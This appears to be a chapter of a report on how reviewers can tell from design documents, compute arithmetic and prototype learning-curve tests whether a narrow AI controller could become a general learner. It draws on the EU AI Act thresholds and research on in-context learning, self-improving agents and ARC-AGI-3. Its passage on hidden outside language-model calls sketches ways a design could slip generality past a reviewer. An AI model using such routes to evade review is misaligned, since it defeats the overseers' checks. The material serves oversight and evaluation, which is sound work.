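Regulators also have to judge generality from documents. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell a "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company can't easily tell from that wording whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler test. A model should count as general-purpose if

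- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

A model that passes this test doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and one that fails still counts if it turns out to be general. The guidelines call computing an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. They do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to its Q&A page.

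For a large language model of the usual kind, the amount of computing is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight and token to make a prediction, and four more to work out how the weights should change. The guidelines apply this to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens:

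6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is a quarter below the threshold. Training the same network on 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion would have put it over, but a third more text would hardly have changed what kind of system it was. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it above the threshold.

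The threshold also depends on whom the Commission wanted to regulate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft threshold was 10²², which the 3.8-billion-weight model would have exceeded. The European Commission explains in a footnote that universities and non-profits had trained several of the draft's smaller examples only for research, and that it considered these unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. That is a sensible way to decide whom to regulate, but it has little to do with how much a system can learn.

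A pre-construction review needs the estimate before training starts. The guidelines explicitly ask for this only at a second, higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Companies should estimate their total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will cross that threshold. For the 10²³ test, the guidelines require an estimate but set no deadline. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. So for most designs, the European test does not require anyone to judge generality before building.

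A reviewer could easily apply it that early, though, because the design includes the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing budget. The Commission also allows an error of 30 percent in the estimate.

### Design C under the European test

Suppose design C has 10 million weights and sees, for each of its 20,000 simulated plants, a log of 1,000 entries with twelve readings each. If every reading is one token and training goes through all the logs 100 times, D is 2.4 × 10¹⁰ and the formula gives

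6 × 10⁷ × (2.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The estimate for design C is about 70,000 times below the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to compare items across a long log, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be about 7,000 times below the threshold.

| System | Training computing (FLOP) | Generates language, images or video? | Result under the European test |
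|---|---|---|---|
| Design C | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | No | Not general-purpose |
| Larger 2017 transformer | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Yes | Not general-purpose |
| Language model, 3.8 billion weights | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | Not general-purpose, unless it proves general |
| Language model, 600 million weights | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | General-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes | Exempt if it can only transcribe |
| Model of weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | Not general-purpose if it can only do that |

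Design C also fails the second condition, because it outputs pump speeds and predicted readings. The last row of the table is the guidelines' closest example to a cooling controller. Even with 10²⁴ FLOP, design C would probably not be covered.

Drexler's compact learner escapes the first condition because training computation depends on the product of network size and data, and a system can have a broad ability to learn without a lot of either. Language models need so much computation largely because they pick up knowledge from trillions of words. The compact learner leaves out nearly all of that knowledge, so it would need far fewer weights. The second condition, generating language, also misses small general learners. The Commission chose language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. That is a fair description of current products, but the condition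 leaves out learners that take in other subjects as plain numbers.

The exception for models that turn out to be general could in principle cover design C. But someone would first have to discover that it is general, and the test is meant to save companies from having to investigate that. It is also unclear whether the Act's wording covers design C. The Act's criterion is what a model can competently perform, but a general learner may be incompetent at everything until it has seen some examples. Design C cannot forecast traffic with an empty log. If it could learn to do so from a month of traffic data, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it was "capable" of the task on the day of the review.

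None of this counts against the European test for its own purpose of identifying commercial models that other companies will build on. A reviewer could also use its threshold to ask for a very good explanation when a cooling controller would take more than 10²³ FLOP to train, though a figure below that is no reassurance.

The same arithmetic can expose a mismatch between the training a design describes and the processor time requested for it. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a graphics processor with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at half that speed on average. On such a processor, design C's training would take under three hours, or a little over a day if the formula's estimate is ten times too low. If the proposing system asks for 1,000 processor-hours, the reviewer should find out what the rest is for. It may be for something innocent, such as repeated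 runs to tune the settings, or for training that the description leaves out.

### What the documents do reveal

A reviewer can establish some facts about a design without forecasting how training will go. The guidelines list what a company should supply when it argues that its model is less capable than the computing suggests. The list includes the architecture, the number of weights and training examples, how the company selected and processed the data, the forms of input and output, the expected context length (how much input the model can take in at once) and the expected use of tools. A reviewer could ask for the same items with every design, along with the code that generates the training tasks.

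That code matters because the number of tasks can be misleading. One simulator might produce 20,000 plants by changing the weather and the building's size around a single layout. Another might draw a new layout for each plant, shuffle the order of the sensors and vary the equations that connect them. Both designs would have 20,000 training tasks, but only the second simulator makes it hard for the network to succeed by relying on what it remembers from earlier plants. The reviewer should check what differs between the tasks as well as how many there are.

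Memory is also easy to determine from the documents. For design C, the main figure is the maximum length of the log. A log of 1,000 entries with twelve 16-bit readings each takes up 24 kilobytes, so it is hard to explain why a controller with that log would reserve 24 gigabytes. Files, databases and the controller's own past settings also count towards total memory.

A design may also get its generality from an outside system. Suppose the proposing system adds one rule to design A, the fixed table. If no other rule matches the current readings, the controller sends the past day's log to a commercial language model over the internet and applies the settings it returns. The design still has no weights and needs no training compute of its own, but the installed controller can now use a model that has learned from much of the internet and can learn new tasks from its input. The European test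 would apply to the language model and its supplier, while the controller would be a product that uses the model.

Calls like this are probably the best warning sign in a design's documents. The reviewer doesn't have to predict what a network will learn, because the general model already exists and other people have tested it. A search for web addresses, access keys and known software libraries will find the obvious cases. It can miss calls made through a library with an uninformative name or an address that the controller reads from a settings file, so the building's network should block every connection that the design doesn't declare. Finding no calls is much weaker evidence, since design C makes none.

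Engineers may also use a general model only in training. They could have a large language model choose pump settings for thousands of simulated days, then train a small network to copy its choices, a method called distillation. The guidelines do not count the computing used to create the large model. If the small network is trained only on cooling decisions, it may well end up narrow, but if the large model also provides examples on other subjects, the network could pick up some of its breadth. The reviewer needs to see the questions the engineers gave the large model, since "trained on synthetic data" could describe either case.

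Some calls to an outside language model are harmless. For example, a controller might use one to write a monthly report for the building manager. If that text is never used to control the pumps, the controller stays as narrow as before. The reviewer therefore has to trace where each answer goes. When an answer can affect the plant, the approval should also name the exact version of the model, because the supplier could otherwise replace it without any change to the design.

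## Experiments on when training produces a general learner

Design C calls no outside model, so its documents don't show what training would turn it into. Researchers have studied that question by training the same network many times, changing one thing at a time and testing each trained network. The result depends on the data, the scale, the length of training and sometimes luck.

### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

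Kirsch and colleagues needed far more tasks than anyone had collected, so they manufactured them from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Task number k is

D⁽ᵏ⁾ = {(A⁽ᵏ⁾xᵢ, ρ⁽ᵏ⁾(yᵢ))},

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its digit, A⁽ᵏ⁾ is a matrix of random numbers and ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a random reordering of the ten labels. Multiplying by the matrix turns each pixel into a random mixture of all the original pixels, so the picture looks like static. In one task every scrambled 3 might carry the label 7, and in another the label 0. Knowing what digits look like is then little help on a new task, and the network has to work out the labels from examples.

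The team used an ordinary transformer. It received 100 images from one task, one at a time, and predicted each image's label using the correct labels of the earlier images. Its weights stayed fixed during tests, so any improvement along the sequence was in-context learning.

For comparison, the team trained a plain classifier that saw only one image at a time. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it stored each task separately. Once the transformer was large enough and had enough training tasks, it could also handle an apparently unlimited number of new scramblings.

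As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer passed through three of the four types that Kirsch and colleagues distinguish. With few tasks, it memorized them and needed no examples, since a single scrambled image can be enough to identify the scrambling that produced it. With more tasks, it used task identification and improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from training. It became a general-purpose learner only with 8,192 or more tasks, and then improved on new scramblings of digits and even on scrambled pictures of clothing.

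That number varies even within their paper. In another experiment, transformers trained on 16,384 tasks still memorized, while 65,536 tasks were enough for general learning.

Training length matters too. In one run, the error barely moved for about 35,000 steps, and performance on unseen tasks got slightly worse. Then the error dropped sharply as the network began to learn from examples. Anyone who stopped training at step 30,000 would have seen no sign of a general learner. The plateau lengthened with more tasks and shortened when the network processed more tasks before each change to its weights. Using the same label order for a fixed share of the training data removed the plateau completely, but that choice would look like a minor detail in a design document.

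### How general the learner was

For their main comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on about 33 million tasks, all made from digits. They tested it on several datasets, giving it 99 labeled examples from each and asking for the label of the next image. They did the same with an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network. They also tested a small classifier that learned from the same examples by gradient descent. All the datasets have ten classes, so guessing gets about 10 percent right.

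| Test images | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Random images with random labels | 100% | 59% | 100% |

The 62 percent accuracy on clothing is impressive for a network trained only on digits. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was only 19 percent, but gradient descent did even worse, so the low score partly reflects the difficulty of learning about photographs from 99 examples. When the team passed the images through a network already trained on a large photograph collection, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 percent. The transformer could therefore learn a range of image tasks, though some very poorly, and it worked only with inputs of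 a fixed size.

### Memory and the number of weights

An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and has to carry everything it has learned forward in a fixed list of numbers, 256 of them in this comparison. A transformer can look back at all the earlier examples. Kirsch and colleagues estimate that its accessible memory grows in proportion to

(size of each stored key) × (number of layers) × (length of the sequence).

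With their default settings, this is 32 × 4 × 100 = 12,800, before counting the eight parallel attention heads. The difference is clearest on the random images, which have no pattern to find, so the only way to succeed is to remember which label went with which image.

The LSTM's scores alone are weak evidence about memory, because the team had trouble training larger LSTMs. But they also varied the memory of several architectures and found that memory predicted learning ability better than the number of weights did. Networks with similar memory learned about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights.

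A reviewer who checks only the number of weights can therefore miss the main limit on what a design could learn in use. Design C has only 10 million weights, but if each reading is one token, its log of 1,000 entries is 12,000 tokens long, 120 times the length of the sequences in these experiments. The reviewer could shorten the log to limit general learning, but this would also make it harder for the controller to learn about cooling.

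### A similar change with photographs

Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*, saw something similar in a less artificial setting. Their transformer, CAMeLU, sorts photographs into five classes, given one or five examples of each. They made each training task from five unlabeled photographs, treating each photograph as its own class and using altered copies as examples. The images to classify were further copies, each blended with a smaller share of an unrelated photograph.

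As training went on, accuracy on other datasets changed little at first, then rose, then leveled off. Vettoruzzo and colleagues call these stages memorization, learning and generalization. The rise took about 10 epochs (rounds of 500 training tasks) for everyday photographs, but up to 40 for specialized collections of birds and aircraft. A reviewer who tested only on birds could conclude too early that the network was narrow.

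A closely related network trained on labeled photographs showed no such rise when the team trained and tested both networks on the same small dataset. The team suggests that CAMeLU's way of making tasks produced more variety. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiments, because the team tracked training time instead of varying the number of tasks. The curves also show only the change since the first epoch, so a flat curve could mean the network was good from the start. In addition, all the photographs first went through a separate network that had already learned a lot about images.

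### Runs that differ only by chance

The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. Kirsch and colleagues trained small transformers on varying numbers of tasks, using 32 seeds for each number. Near 6,000 tasks, the runs fell into two clusters, memorizers and general learners, with almost none in between. With more tasks, every run became a general learner.

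Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same split in a setting that is easier to analyze. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict random sequences of ten symbols. Each task was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. A network can memorize the tables it trained on and work out which one produced a given sequence. Or it can count how often each symbol has followed each of the others in the sequence so far, which works for any table. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some learned to count early in training, and others still had not after 50,000 steps.

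*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different skill, adding numbers longer than those in training, with high-scoring and low-scoring clusters of seeds at many network sizes. Some experiments are less sensitive to chance, but a reviewer can't assume that one training run represents all runs of a design. If half of a design's runs produce general learners, there is still a one-in-eight chance that three runs will produce none.

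### Variety as well as number

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of training tasks directly. Each task was a rule that multiplies ten inputs by ten weights and adds the results. A rule's weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the angle between two rules' directions shows how different the rules are. The team trained transformers on rules within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, then tested them on rules from all directions, including nearly opposite ones.

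When the training rules lay within an angle of less than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on the kinds of rule they had trained on. Above that angle, they did about equally well on all rules, even though training had left out part of the space. The change happened at the same angle for networks with two, three and ten layers. Noise in the data moved the change to about 135 degrees. For more complicated rules, the change happened at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the team drew the weights.

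Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the number of rules, from 4 to 2,048, and how much the rules differed. Networks trained on too few rules memorized them, those trained on many varied rules could learn any rule, and those trained on many similar rules could learn new ones only within the training range. The property company should want design C to behave like this last group. Given only a few examples, these specialized networks also beat least squares, the standard general method. A controller trained only on realistic cooling plants might therefore adapt to a new building faster than a more general one.

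A controller also needs varied goals in training if it is to learn broadly. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid on which an agent has to find the most rewarding square. A three-by-three grid has 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. Adding either arrangements or reward rules improved performance in new situations, but the agents did about as well there as in training only when they had trained on a varied mixture of both. DiscoRL's better results with more environments also fit this finding. If all 20,000 of design C's plants have the same goal, the controller may learn to handle new plants but not new goals.

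### Learning that fades

More training can make a network less general. When Gibson and colleagues trained a transformer on between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it first learned to count, but later went back to memorized tables and lost its ability to predict new chains. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training chains because the network can recognize a familiar chain from fewer symbols than counting needs. Training therefore favors memorization as long as the network has room to store the tables.

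Above about 7,000 chains, the network seems to lack the capacity to store all the tables, and it keeps counting. The team extrapolated this figure from how long the general stage lasted with fewer chains, and another of their estimates is near 5,000. The figure depends on the size of the network. In a simplified version, removing one layer from the part that looks up the tables lowered it about tenfold. A larger network could therefore end up narrower than a small one after long enough training on the same tasks.

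The figure of 94 depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two methods. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled it by slowing down the part of the network that learns to count. They raised it about tenfold by including the chain's identity in the network's input, which made memorizing easier. A training log that includes an identification number for each plant might have a similar effect on design C, although nobody has tested this.

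*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) shows that the order can also be reversed. In-context learning faded during training on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, but on a task of fitting sine curves, the network relied on its weights first and began to learn from examples later. Fading also requires that memorization is possible. The main experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) used new classes for every sequence, about 410 million sets in all, far too many for the network to store. Generating a new plant for every training log, instead of reusing the same 20,000, would similarly rule out memorizing them.

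### Can theory predict the threshold?

For simple rules like those of Goddard and colleagues, there is now a mathematical account of why a network would generalize before it memorizes. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, start from the predictor that does best on the training tasks. After seeing examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), it takes an average of all the training rules, giving rule t, with weights βₜ, an importance of

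exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / 2ε²),

where ε is the amount of noise in the data. A rule that fits the examples badly has almost no importance, so in practice the predictor picks the closest rule it already knows. This is ideal for familiar tasks and poor for new ones.

Turnbull and Simon then write this predictor as a sum of terms, from simple to complicated. The simplest term is the average of the training rules. The next term estimates the rule from the examples by multiplying each input by its answer and summing the results. This estimate works for any rule of this type, including new ones. Only the more complicated terms contain the details needed to memorize particular training rules. The simple models in the theory learn the terms in roughly this order, so they generalize partway through training and memorize later.

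The account also implies that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. Using three inputs and four carefully balanced tasks, Turnbull and Simon trained a simple model that generalized almost perfectly and kept doing so through a billion training samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on several sets of 256 tasks. The transformers trained on ordinary random tasks generalized and then began to memorize, while those trained on a set adjusted to match a bell curve more closely stayed general throughout.

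*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a definite threshold for rules of this type, where the number of training tasks equals the number of inputs. Turnbull and Simon point out that the simplified transformers in most theories of this kind cannot represent the memorizing predictor, so they cannot show fading. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces both outcomes, but it marks the boundary only with a rule of thumb, test error six times training error, which nobody can check before training.

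Timing in language models may be more predictable. The counting in Gibson and colleagues' transformer relies on an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the number of weight updates before these heads appear is roughly

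e^13.54 × B^(−0.470) × C^(−0.589),

where B is the batch size (the number of texts per update) and C is the length of each text. With a batch of 16, that is about 18,000 updates for texts of 64 tokens and 3,500 for texts of 1,024. But Gibson and colleagues predicted, and confirmed in simplified transformers, that longer sequences delay induction heads. The two results come from different data and training methods, and a reviewer of design C has no way to know which would apply to logs from cooling plants.

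### What 20,000 plants would do

There is good evidence that models generally shift from memorizing to generalizing as their training tasks become more varied. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), for instance, describes this shift in every setting it covers. But the point at which the shift happens varies greatly.

| Source | What one task is | Where learning of new tasks begins |
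|---|---|---|
| Turnbull and Simon | Weighted sum of 3 inputs | 4 tasks, if carefully balanced |
| *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment* | Weighted sum, in theory | As many tasks as inputs |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chain with 10 symbols | About 94 tasks, but about 7,000 for it to last |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled, relabeled images | From about 6,000 to more than 16,384 tasks |
| Goddard and colleagues | Weighted sum of 10 inputs | A spread of about 120 degrees, with enough tasks |

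The threshold of 8,192 tasks for scrambled digits can't tell us whether design C will be a general learner. Every new scrambling of the digits is very different from the others, while 20,000 plants that differ only in their weather might be worth no more than a handful of distinct tasks. For the same reason, using only 5,000 plants wouldn't be grounds to approve the design. Most of these experiments also test only new tasks of the same kind as in training, which for design C would mean another cooling plant. These experiments don't show how many simulated plants it would take before the controller could learn traffic flow.

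The experiments help the reviewer judge the differences between the simulated plants. Shuffling the sensors and varying the equations is close to what Kirsch and colleagues did to the digits, and is more likely to produce a general learner. Drawing thousands of realistic plants from a limited range is closer to how Goddard and colleagues produced their specialists. The company loses little by choosing realistic plants, since it only needs to cool buildings. The reviewer still can't be sure that the range is limited enough, because nobody has a measure for cooling plants that works like the angle between two rules. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure similarity for more general tasks.

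If an approval lapses when anyone changes the data or the scale, it should therefore also lapse when anyone changes the log length, the batch size or the number of training steps. For the same reason, a prototype trained on 500 plants might stay narrow where the full design would not. The approval should also cover versions saved during training. Design C goes through its 20,000 logs 100 times, which gives it many chances to memorize them, so a copy saved after 20 passes could be a general learner even if the final controller is not. The company should also test the controller again after retraining it with a new seed, even if the design is unchanged.

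## Testing a small prototype for the ability to learn

The published thresholds for scrambled digits and Markov chains don't carry over to cooling plants, so the reviewer may learn more by having the engineers train a small version of design C and measuring what it can learn. This prototype would run in a sandbox, with no connection to a building or the internet. The full-size controller might not behave like the prototype, but that is a separate problem. Measuring the prototype's ability to learn takes some care, because most tests of AI systems measure skill instead.

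Suppose prototypes X and Y each have to sort items into ten classes. X gets 60 percent right with no examples and still gets 60 percent right after 1,000. Y starts at 10 percent, which is no better than guessing, and reaches 55 percent. A benchmark that gives each system one score would rank X higher, because X scores higher throughout, even though only Y has learned anything.

### The learning-curve test

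The reviewer starts by choosing held-out domains, such as traffic flow, protein measurements and text. Design C reads only rows of twelve numbers, so someone has to convert every domain into that form. The conversion should be crude, for example one number per letter, because with a pretrained encoder in front of design C, the test would mostly measure the encoder. Woerner and colleagues passed their data through pretrained encoders, which accounted for nearly all of TAIL's success on film reviews and music.

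In each domain, the prototype receives 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and finally 1,000 examples, the most its log can hold. After each step it answers new questions from the same domain, and the reviewer plots its error against the number of examples. Where the prototype has to act instead of predict, the horizontal axis shows the number of actions. Every domain starts from the same saved copy, so what the prototype learns about traffic can't help it with proteins. If the company plans to install the training loop along with the controller, the loop must also run during the test.

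A falling curve is not yet evidence that the prototype is learning the task. At first it may answer in the range of pump speeds when the task calls for 0 or 1, and a few examples would be enough to correct that. The reviewer therefore needs copies of the prototype for comparison. One copy has its log erased before every question, so it cannot learn and its curve stays flat. Another receives the same examples with the answers shuffled among the inputs. It can pick up the range of the answers and how common each one is, but not how they depend on the inputs. The amount learned about task T from n examples is then

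L_T(n) = R_T(shuffled answers, n) − R_T(true answers, n),

where R_T is the average error.

A flat curve can also mislead, because the task may be too hard to learn from so few examples. The reviewer can check this by giving the same examples to a method known to learn. When Kirsch and colleagues tried gradient descent on 99 pictures of house numbers, it scored 10 percent, the same as guessing. A flat curve on that task would therefore be almost no evidence about whether design C can learn.

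Evaluators then have to repeat the whole test on prototypes trained with different random seeds. If a share q of training runs produces general learners, the chance that none of s runs produces one is (1 − q)^s. When half the runs produce general learners, this chance is about 3 percent with five seeds. When only a fifth do, getting it below 5 percent takes 14 seeds.

### Curves for the three cooling designs

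These are the curves a reviewer could expect. In the two-switch task from the discussion of proofs, the answer is 1 if exactly one switch is on.

| Design | New cooling plant | Two switches | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Design B | Falls, then levels off above zero | Flat | Falls somewhat |
| Design C, if training made it a specialist | Falls | Flat | Flat |
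| Design C, if training made it a general learner | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Design B will learn if someone connects it to traffic data, because traffic in the next five minutes depends a lot on traffic in the last five, and a linear formula over a dozen roadside counters would capture much of that. A reviewer who rejects every design with a falling error curve in a held-out domain will therefore reject a harmless regression. Plotting the error of ordinary least squares on the same chart would help, because design B can never do better than that line, while design C might. A curve that falls well below the line in several unrelated domains would be a good reason to stop the project.

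The reviewer cannot use the test to predict which of the last two rows will apply to design C. The rows show that testing on more cooling plants would not help distinguish the two cases, since both versions of design C improve there.

### Measuring the capacity to improve

The most complete worked example of this kind of measurement involves programs that learn by rewriting their own code. In *Hyperagents* (2026, latest version November), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built programs with two parts. A task agent does a job, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. A meta agent edits the program's code, including its own, to produce a better version. Both parts call commercial language models whose weights never change. The system archives all working versions and favors developing those that score well and have led to few new versions.

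Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a meta agent gets better at improving things in general or only at improving the jobs it has practiced. They measure this with improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent starts from a task agent A and writes up to k new versions, A¹ to Aᵏ, each of which may build on earlier ones. Then

imp@k = score of the best new version − score of A.

The meta agent has to stay fixed, because otherwise the measure would mix the meta agent's ability to improve task agents with its ability to improve itself.

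Choosing the "best" version by its test score can also exaggerate improvement. Suppose 50 versions each have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and each takes the same kind of 100-question test. By chance alone, the luckiest would score about 61 percent, an apparent gain of 11 points with no real improvement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by picking the winner on one set of 100 tasks and reporting its score on another.

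Their transfer experiment began with five runs of 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting the fate of conference papers and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. From each run, the team took the version whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations. They then moved these five programs to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score was the share of grades that matched human experts' grades.

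Before any attempts at the new job, the transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.0. The starting agents, which had no practice at anything, had the same median, as did agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving system that the team had adapted by hand to the two practice jobs. A test of skill at that point would not have distinguished the three groups. After 50 attempts, the transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, while the other two groups still had a median of 0.0.

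The team also transferred the two parts separately.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes the improvements. The table also shows why repeated runs are useful. One run that transferred only the task agent scored 0.56, and someone who saw only that run would have wrongly credited the task agent.

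Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to general tools that the meta agents wrote for themselves during practice, without being told to. One was a tracker that compares scores across versions. Another was a file of notes, which recorded, for example, that version 55 judged papers too harshly and version 64 was more balanced. The team did set out to make a system that could improve at any task, so this doesn't show a narrow request producing a general learner. But if a cooling controller is allowed to edit its own code, the reviewer should expect that practice on cooling could produce similar tools, and that they would work just as well on other tasks.

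### How much of the 0.630 is learning

The score of 0.630 overstates what the programs learned, for reasons that Zhang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Much of the performance comes from the frozen language models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes and o4-mini did the grading, and both already had considerable mathematical ability. The transferred hyperagents needed 50 attempts to get close to the 0.670 that ProofAutoGrader, a single prompt people wrote for this job, scores on the same test without any learning.

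The zero at the start is also partly an artifact. The scoring program could not read the format of the starting agent's answers, so the agent would have scored 0.0 however well the language model understood the proofs. Some of the later gain therefore comes from learning to answer in a readable format. In the learning-curve test, the copy with shuffled answers corrects for this. *Hyperagents* has no such control, but it includes a run that started from ProofAutoGrader, which already answers in a readable format. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The four-point gain on the full benchmark may be a fairer guide to how much these systems improve once the format is right, although a grader that already works well is also harder to improve.

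The 0.0 for the starting agents also needs caution, because they could improve under other conditions. In a separate comparison, the team let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves and allowed 200 rounds instead of 50. The starting agents then reached 0.610 and the transferred ones 0.640, a difference that is not statistically significant, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. Practice on the earlier jobs seems to have made the programs learn faster without raising the level they eventually reached. A reviewer who stopped after 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent would have wrongly concluded that the starting agent could hardly improve.

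Five runs are also close to the minimum for a result like this. Zhang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of runs. With five pairs, the smallest p-value the exact one-sided version can give is 1/32, or about 0.03, even if all five pairs differ in the same direction. The gap here is so large that this limit hardly matters, but five runs would be too few to show that a prototype learns if its curve fell only slightly.

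A reviewer using imp@k on a self-modifying design could supply a working answer format from the start and repeat the test with a weaker language model inside the design. If most of the gain disappeared, it would have depended largely on the language model, which the reviewer can look up and test separately. If the gain remained, the reviewer would have more reason to suspect the design itself.

### Learning unfamiliar games

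Other tests compare how quickly people and AI systems learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name, made up of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) describes the games as 64-by-64 grids and counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

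The scoring rewards learning from little experience. Level l has weight l, so later levels count for more. If people typically need h_l actions to finish the level and the system needs a_l, the level earns its weight multiplied by

min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²).

The game's score is the sum of these points divided by the total weight of all its levels, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a system finishes the first three levels of a six-level game and takes twice as many actions as people do. Those levels carry 6 of the game's 21 units of weight, and the squared ratio of human actions to system actions is ¼, so the system scores about 7 percent. If it had taken as many actions as people do, it would have scored about 29 percent.

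*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organizers, equates this kind of efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable because the score, like a learning curve, relates performance to experience. It depends on how much experience a system needs to reach a fixed goal, whereas a learning curve shows how well the system does after a fixed amount of experience. But the score doesn't measure learning alone, since a system that has understood a game can still waste actions through poor planning.

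Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system in a July 2025 preview, a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 12.58 percent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on the full benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

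The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

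| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The harness affects other models' scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW adds that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

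ARC Prize now publishes both figures but keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. That is sensible for comparing models, but a reviewer has a different purpose and should give more weight to the higher figure. The model's weights were the same in both columns, and the low scores did not reflect a limit on what it could learn. This fits Kirsch and colleagues' finding that accessible memory predicts learning ability better than the number of weights does. If the engineers test design C's prototype with a log of 100 entries and then install a controller with a log of 1,000, the test could miss most of what the controller can learn. The prototype should have at least as much memory as the installed system, counting every file and database that system can reach.

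### Why Astra's score is not a score for its design

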